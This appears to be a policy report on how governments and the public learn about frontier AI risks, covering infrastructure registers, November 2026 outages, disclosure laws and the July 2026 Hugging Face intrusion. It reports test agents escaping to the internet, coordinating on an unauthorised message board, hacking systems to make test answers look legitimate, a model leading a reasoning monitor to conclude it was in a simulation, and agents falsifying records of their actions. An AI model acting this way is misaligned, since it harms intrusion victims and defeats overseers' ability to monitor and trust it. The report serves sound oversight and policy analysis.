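The inventories also cover only federal agencies, while private companies and local authorities run most American power and water systems. An inventory could in principle include an AI tool that helps manage air traffic, because a federal agency does that work, but not one used at a city's water plant.

The European Union's AI Act, which covers private companies, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most high-risk systems go into a central EU database, much of which the public can read. But critical infrastructure systems go into national registers, which the Act does not require to be public.

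These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved the date to 2 December 2027. A search now would find few or no entries, however widely operators were using AI. Even after the duties start, some systems will be missing at first, because those already on the market generally come under the rules only when their design changes significantly.

The definition of a safety component is also narrow. An assistant that helps a power company's staff write reports doesn't qualify. According to the Act's introductory text, a tool used only for cybersecurity doesn't either, so a European water company could use Mythos to find and patch flaws without registering anything.

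A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the list shows which programs contain it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now record AI models and datasets. This works best for a model that the supplier ships with the product. Frontier models usually run on someone else's servers, and the product contains only a small piece of software that sends requests to them. The supplier could switch models without changing the list. The list also doesn't normally show whether a person or a model wrote the code.

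In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advised operators to ask suppliers whether and how their products use AI, to keep humans responsible for safety, and to make sure equipment can fall back to a safe state. They also warned against relying on language models for safety decisions. The guidance could help an operator discover a model in a product it already owns. But it is voluntary, and operators don't have to send the suppliers' answers to CISA or anyone else, so there is no national list to search.

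Finding nothing in these records is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular operator depends on a frontier model. Let p be that initial probability and q the chance that a search would reveal the dependence if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the new probability is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If a search that would catch 95% of cases finds nothing, the official's estimate falls from 30% to about 2%. If the search would catch only 10% of cases, the estimate falls only to about 28%. For most infrastructure, the existing registers are closer to the weaker search, so finding nothing in them is little evidence that frontier models are absent.

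### The outages of November 2026

The same problem arose in November 2026, when several well-known services failed within a week and many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations that companies and officials gave. The table adds what is known about AI in each case.

| Date | Service | Stated cause | Known connection with AI |
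|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | Failure in a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix | Microsoft denied that AI or agents caused it |
| 13 November | US air traffic control | A new router flooded the network with messages | None in the official account |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | A second-hand report that bank executives blamed patching |
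| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | The NSA's internal classified network | Maintenance on PHP, a programming language | AI had helped to find flaws in PHP |

The air traffic failure has the fullest explanation. Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that technicians had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The router set off a flood of messages that made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped flights for more than four hours.

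The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker answered that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

None of these explanations involves AI. Investigators identified the place, the device and what the technicians did, and the companies had a strong incentive to name another cause if they knew of one. This is good evidence that no AI agent brought down the network. It is much weaker evidence that no model wrote any of the router's software, because an account of the installation would not necessarily mention how the software was written.

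Microsoft's denial has a similar limit. The company attributed the outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said the problem did not stem from "AI / agents". That probably rules out an agent making a bad change on its own, but Microsoft did not say what the fix was for. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and had predicted that it would release more patches than usual, so the fix might have addressed a flaw that AI had found, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

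The NSA's outage is the clearest case of an indirect link between AI and critical infrastructure. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, which runs many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching had "caused some of these systems to not come back up" as expected.

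Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that a source confirmed Clayton's explanation, but that it remained unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. AI helped find flaws in PHP, but that doesn't establish that it found the one whose patch caused trouble at the NSA. If it did, the discovery made the patch urgent, but people still decided how quickly to install it and how much to test it first.

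Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) extends this explanation to disruptions in banking and travel, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. The theory explains why failures might cluster without an attacker, since many organisations were rushing to change their systems at the same time. It fits the air traffic case less well, because L3Harris was installing the router as part of an upgrade to an outdated network, and the first attempt was three weeks before the outage.

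Some coverage overstated AI's role. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, attributes the outages to AI, but the article describes people installing too many security updates at once. It relies on a Washington Sun report of what bank executives and NSA sources had told Congress. A congressional official quoted there said organisations were pushing through more patches "than the system was designed for".

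Official reassurances mostly did not address whether AI models were involved. Clayton told Congress that the failures were separate and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", which could be true even if a model had found the flaws behind some of the patches or written some of the faulty code. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, thought the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view.

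To determine whether a frontier model played a part in an outage, an investigator would need to know which change caused the failure, why the organisation made it, and who or what wrote the code. The public knows most of this about the FAA outage and about half of it about the NSA outage. JPMorgan Chase disclosed only a software bug and gave the Associated Press no further details. The bug could have come from a hurried patch, model-written code or an ordinary human mistake.

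## What the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed about who finds out

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test, chiefly an unreleased one, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public knows far more about who learned what, and when, in this case than in the November outages. Most of the dates come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, so outsiders rely mainly on the company's own account of what it knew.

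### Nine days without a culprit

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, but it couldn't name the model behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Staff first connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July. Times in the table are measured from 11 July, when the break-in began.

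| Who | Knew of the break-in | Knew that OpenAI's models were responsible | Time without that fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 16 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI | By 17 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| The public | 16 July | 21 July | 10 days |

OpenAI told the public roughly a day after making the connection, so a law requiring faster publication would have saved little time. Faster detection inside the company could have saved up to nine days.

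OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to find out when it did. The alert on 19 July came from a later attack, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have noticed. Hugging Face would then have had to trace the intrusion by itself, though it might have succeeded because it had the name of an OpenAI server.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

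Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability, and those on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

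OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company admitted some of the warning signs could have prompted an earlier response. The public read about the team's May observation three months later, in the August report.

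A rule that relies on companies to report can miss what their leaders don't know. If OpenAI's leaders had written an honest summary for a regulator on 6 July, it would probably have described an outage and a security flaw, but not agents that were secretly communicating. An outside examiner with access to the raw records might have seen more. But the staff on call in June had already linked the activity to the message board, and they let the test continue.

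### How the public account changed

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. The August chronology shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Without that date, a reader of the July statement could easily have assumed that OpenAI detected its models' activity while it was happening.

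Three days after the statement, AI executives were still demanding to know how the intrusion had happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. The company promised a technical report but gave no date.

OpenAI released more details over the following weeks. On 28 July it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The model is therefore an example of the gap that Toner sees in tests tied to release. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, its staff described the message board and the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

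The August report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It also included less technical evidence than the post-mortem Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to study the agents' behaviour. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The paper also sets out the terms of the investigation.

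| Subject | What OpenAI allowed | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August | The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the records from 7 July onwards | They did not examine the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's systems |
| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why | They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
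| Records | About 285 selected transcripts at first, and a much fuller set of 1,196 on the last visit | They had the fuller set for only two days on site |
| Main model | No access; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either | They could not rerun the model to see what it would have done in other circumstances |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Readers cannot see everything the investigators saw |

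METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI did withhold some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company.

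To check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI left out a large group of agents that used the board, though OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

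The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI first said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The investigators later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

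Critics objected that this was not a full independent inquiry. OpenAI set the dates, could redact the findings, and could decide not to invite anyone after the next incident. Some wanted investigators with the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. METR's report partly supports the complaint. The investigators wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

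The critics are right about the terms, but OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. The limit on scope matters more than the redactions for establishing who knew what. METR did not check OpenAI's report or its account of how it responded, so the chronology depends on OpenAI's word, except where Hugging Face could confirm it. A state investigation might establish more. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Whether any statute had required OpenAI to report the intrusion is a separate question.

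The right to redact can also do much more damage than it did here. When METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Other companies look for incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents involved six test runs, about one in 23,500 of those searched.

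In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some test runs with internet access that its earlier search had not covered. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the public heard about at least seven months after it happened. Preparing for an outside investigation thus helped Anthropic find an incident before the investigators had started work.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring but depends on Claude's judgement. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and found that it would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the model involved, Mythos 5, had led the monitor to conclude that the model was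 operating in a simulation.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought the internet was simulated. The company later decided it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR couldn't run a similar test on OpenAI's main model.

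METR has better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. It has at least eight weeks and can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta blamed a mistake by the partner that ran the test, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026).

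Organisations other than the developer can also report incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models had misbehaved in its own hacking tests, where it had deliberately given them internet access. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* lists 19 unauthorised actions, starting on 26 July, by agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately from the three the company found itself. The institute reported publicly nine days after the first action, and it had no commercial reason to protect either developer.

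### Six incidents, or tens of thousands

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites. These incidents were less serious than the intrusion, but the public learned of them up to 11 months after they happened.

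OpenAI also announced a voluntary procedure for future cases. It aims to publish reports of straightforward incidents within six working days, and of those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably be one of these, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. OpenAI said the industry had no common standard for what to disclose.

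Ten days later Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The report, based on unnamed sources, counted any case in which a model took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". The count included failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

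A count that broad depends heavily on how many tests a company runs. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs, on tasks the company had designed to be unsolvable any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 incidents, even if no model reached a real target. The Axios figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's count of four, which covered only unauthorised access to real systems.

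Some of the cases involved real targets. In the days before the Axios report, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe incident the company had seen.

### Disclosed and undisclosed cases

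Supporters of voluntary disclosure can cite several things that OpenAI and Anthropic did. Within six weeks of the intrusion becoming public, OpenAI published embarrassing facts about itself, including the warnings it had missed. Anthropic searched for incidents, corrected its own account of them and released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 case so that others could study it.

But nearly all of this happened after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In July the public still did not know about OpenAI's incidents from October and January or Anthropic's from January, possibly because the companies had not looked for them. OpenAI had little to gain from keeping quiet on 20 July, because Hugging Face already had the name of one of its servers. OpenAI's prompt statement is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it thought nobody outside could find out.

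Nor can a disclosed case show how many others remain hidden. Suppose that the public eventually hears about a proportion r of all serious intrusions by models under test. For each known case, there would then be about

(1 − r) / r

unknown ones. If r is 90%, there is roughly one hidden case for every nine known. If r is 10%, there are nine hidden cases for every one known. The Hugging Face intrusion would have left the same public record either way.

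Hugging Face was probably better placed than most victims to notice and report an intrusion. It is a technology company with its own security team, it used AI models to reconstruct the attack, and it chose to publish what it found. A small business might not have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed a human criminal.

The records a company would search for hidden cases may also be unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no case in which an agent had successfully altered a log afterwards, but could not rule out that some had.

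## What the law makes developers reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of their 2026 incidents voluntarily. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are the only American and European laws written for frontier AI that make developers tell officials about unreleased models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all four laws, companies must tell officials a little about particular internal models, while the public mostly gets general policies.

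### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt from most of them. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

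New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word.

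The EU's rules start at a lower threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. A Code of Practice spells out those duties, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
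|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, mostly from 1 January 2027 | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What officials get on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | The same as New York | A general safety framework, and a detailed report once a model is on the market |
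| Who gets it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency | The AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public gets | The company's safety framework, and a report on each model it releases | The same, and a list of registered developers | The same as New York, and redacted audit reports from 2028 | A summary of each released model's training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed |
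| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ much more than the duties. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

The three state laws require a developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that an internal model will get around its overseers. Illinois requires this framework only from 2028. A state can fine a company for breaking the framework it published, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

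Second, the company must send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone make a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's Code specifies what information developers should disclose about internal models.

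An earlier version of California's bill would have let the public see more. Late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the documents that companies had to publish and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to disclose where its models run or which essential services depend on them. A company registering in New York must list its offices in the state but not its data centres. The state may ask for more information.

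### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $10 billion in revenue uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. From 1 January to 30 June 2027, its staff use the model to write code and run experiments. The model is much stronger than any public one. Some of the staff work in New York, but the company has no staff in Illinois or Europe. Nothing goes wrong, and no outsider gets access to the model.

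| Law | What officials would learn in those six months | What the public would learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whatever the company's risk summaries contain, normally two of them | Nothing |
| New York | The same, because the model operates partly in the state | Nothing |
| Illinois | Probably the same | Nothing |
| European Union | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| US federal rules | Nothing that the company has to tell them | Nothing |

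Even California and New York might not find out how strong the model was. A summary of a risk assessment doesn't have to name the model, give its test scores or compare it with public models. The company could report that it had assessed its internal use and considered the risk low. In California, it could also choose a yearly schedule, if that counted as reasonable, and send its first summary after the six months ended.

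New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that kept a model away from its New York staff and computers could leave it out of its reports there. Illinois limits its registration duty in a similar way, but the text of its law puts no such limit on the summaries. It is less clear whether Illinois could enforce the summary requirement against a company with no presence in the state.

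Having even one European office could bring a developer's internal models under the EU's AI Act. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and under its introductory text, a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models a company uses for real work in the EU would be covered, because they need tools and connections that make them part of a system. Under the same introductory text, models used for purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

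If the company had to comply, it would need to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold, and then submit a detailed report. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption would cover a model that speeds up commercial product development, but they note that nobody has tested the exemption's limits.

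If the company never used the model in Europe but released it there later, the AI Office would learn about those six months after they had ended. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that a company's report on a model describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models.

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Both states define deployment as making the model available to any third party, not only the general public. The company would therefore have to publish its report by the time it gave the model to business partners, unless their access was mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

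This test differs from the one in Anthropic's own policy, which refers to public deployment. Some of Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company published its system card. California's law required a report at that point only if the partners were mainly using the model rather than evaluating it. Finding and fixing flaws in their own software could count as either.

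### Whether any law covered the Hugging Face intrusion

A week after OpenAI's first statement about the intrusion, Toner wrote that no current policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to alert the public "or even a government entity". California's law had by then been in force for almost seven months. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event.

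| Kind of incident | Did the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, since nobody reported harm on anything like that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

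The first three require severe harm, so they exclude most near misses, but the fourth requires none. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Instead, they used an unauthorised message board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so the exception for tests may not apply.

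OpenAI could reply that exploiting a technical weakness isn't deception, and that it had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test. The law also doesn't specify how much evidence would show a "materially" higher risk. A company could in good faith read the definition either way.

If the intrusion did qualify, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected its models to the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been 23 July. OpenAI published its statement on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made the news public any sooner.

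When the reporting period starts could matter more than how many hours it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it can start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. If that was enough, a report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the intrusion. But the evidence in May probably did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

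Toner's claim is weakest in Europe. Kwon and Casper explain that the Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. Companies have five days to report such a breach. Some of the agents were running a public model, so OpenAI couldn't easily have argued that the main model's unreleased status put the whole incident outside the rules. As a signatory, OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report by about 25 July, but the Commission had no power to fine anyone until 2 August.

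Toner was therefore right that no frontier AI law required OpenAI to tell the public, but probably wrong that none required it to tell a government.

### Three gaps in the laws

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators had introduced in September 2025. They found that all four left gaps in the oversight of internal models.

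One problem is that the laws' scope is unclear. California's and New York's laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. It could depend on how many people use a model, for how long, or how much of the company's work relies on the results. The federal bill would require all developers of advanced AI to cooperate with government testing, but it would enforce this mainly by banning them from releasing models without complying. That ban would have little effect on a company that kept its models in-house.

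Later changes have not closed this gap. New York's final text leaves "extensively" undefined, and Illinois copied the word. New York's new office can write rules, so it could define the term. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to set a clearer boundary. A law could apply once a model does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with weaker safeguards. This would tie the law closely to the risk, but regulators would depend on the company to tell them when a model met one of these conditions. Alternatively, a law could apply once a company had used a fixed amount of compute to run a model. Regulators could check that more easily, though the law might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

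Another gap is that companies assess models at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day. By March the system may be much more capable, even if the company considered each change too small to report.

Quarterly reports can miss a whole model as well as gradual changes. OpenAI began using its Navier–Stokes model on 1 September 2026 and announced it a week later. A company that filed its summary on 31 August would not have had to file another until the end of November.

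The EU's Code partly avoids this problem by linking new assessments to changes such as extra tools or more inference compute. But the company decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier case for safety. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 and happen only once a year, though an auditor will be able to check what the company did between reports.

The last gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can demand details only from a company that the law covers, but may need those details to know whether the law covers the company. Under the federal bill, for example, officials could request code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know which companies to ask.

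Registration solves the first part of this problem in New York, and Illinois has since adopted it. It gives officials a list of companies but not of models. Illinois's law also goes further than any that Kwon and Casper studied by requiring outside auditors, who can see unredacted documents. Before that, the main protection was a ban on materially false statements, which is hard to enforce without access to those documents.

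States could also compare what a company tells each of them. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### The federal government

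The US government once required broader reporting than any state does now. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied during development, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model in-house.

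The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and computing power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, estimated at 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, would be at about 20 times that threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule.

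Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Because that window is counted back from a release date, it doesn't cover models that a company doesn't plan to release. The administration has refused to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it covers such models in some other way.

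The government can also pressure companies without a disclosure law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies may therefore tell officials much more than the law requires, but such disclosure depends on the officials in charge and leaves no public record.

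Congress has three major proposals for a more formal system, none of which has passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on a model that never leaves the company |
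|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on whether evaluations cover internal models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Approval alone would not reach it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could see it in use |

The SAFE AI Act would reveal the most to officials about what companies have not released, but it is also the furthest from becoming law. It is still a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

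### What a company must tell investors

Securities law covers some subjects that the state AI laws leave out. When a company sells shares to the American public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, its prospectus must describe the main risks to the business and, where material, the company's principal properties and the contracts it depends on. A large data centre lease could therefore appear in a filing to investors even if no state AI regulator had asked about it. Companies can usually redact contract terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential.

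A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A small chance that a model will cause a disaster might be material if the disaster could ruin the company. Harm to other people matters under this test mainly through what it would cost shareholders, for example in lawsuits or lost customers.

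The company in San Francisco might have to mention its hidden model if the model was likely to transform its sales. It could probably describe the dangers in general terms, by warning that models under development may behave unpredictably. Staying silent is also safer for a company than giving a misleading account. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule. They have to show that the omission made one of the company's statements misleading.

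Listed companies also have to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. The rule concerns a company's own systems and information, so breaking into somebody else's servers might not trigger disclosure. OpenAI's agents also broke into its own research systems, but the rule didn't apply because OpenAI was a private company in July.

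### China's filing rules

China's main rules for generative AI focus on services for the public. Since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can ask about the source, size and type of the training data. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process.

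The rules exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore use a model internally for six months without filing anything under them. Chinese officials may learn more than Californian officials about an ordinary chatbot before its launch, but they would learn less about an internal model from these filings.

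### What regulators have received

Outsiders know almost nothing about the reports that companies have filed. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Each state will publish a yearly report on incidents without naming the companies, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three has to publish anything about the internal-use summaries.

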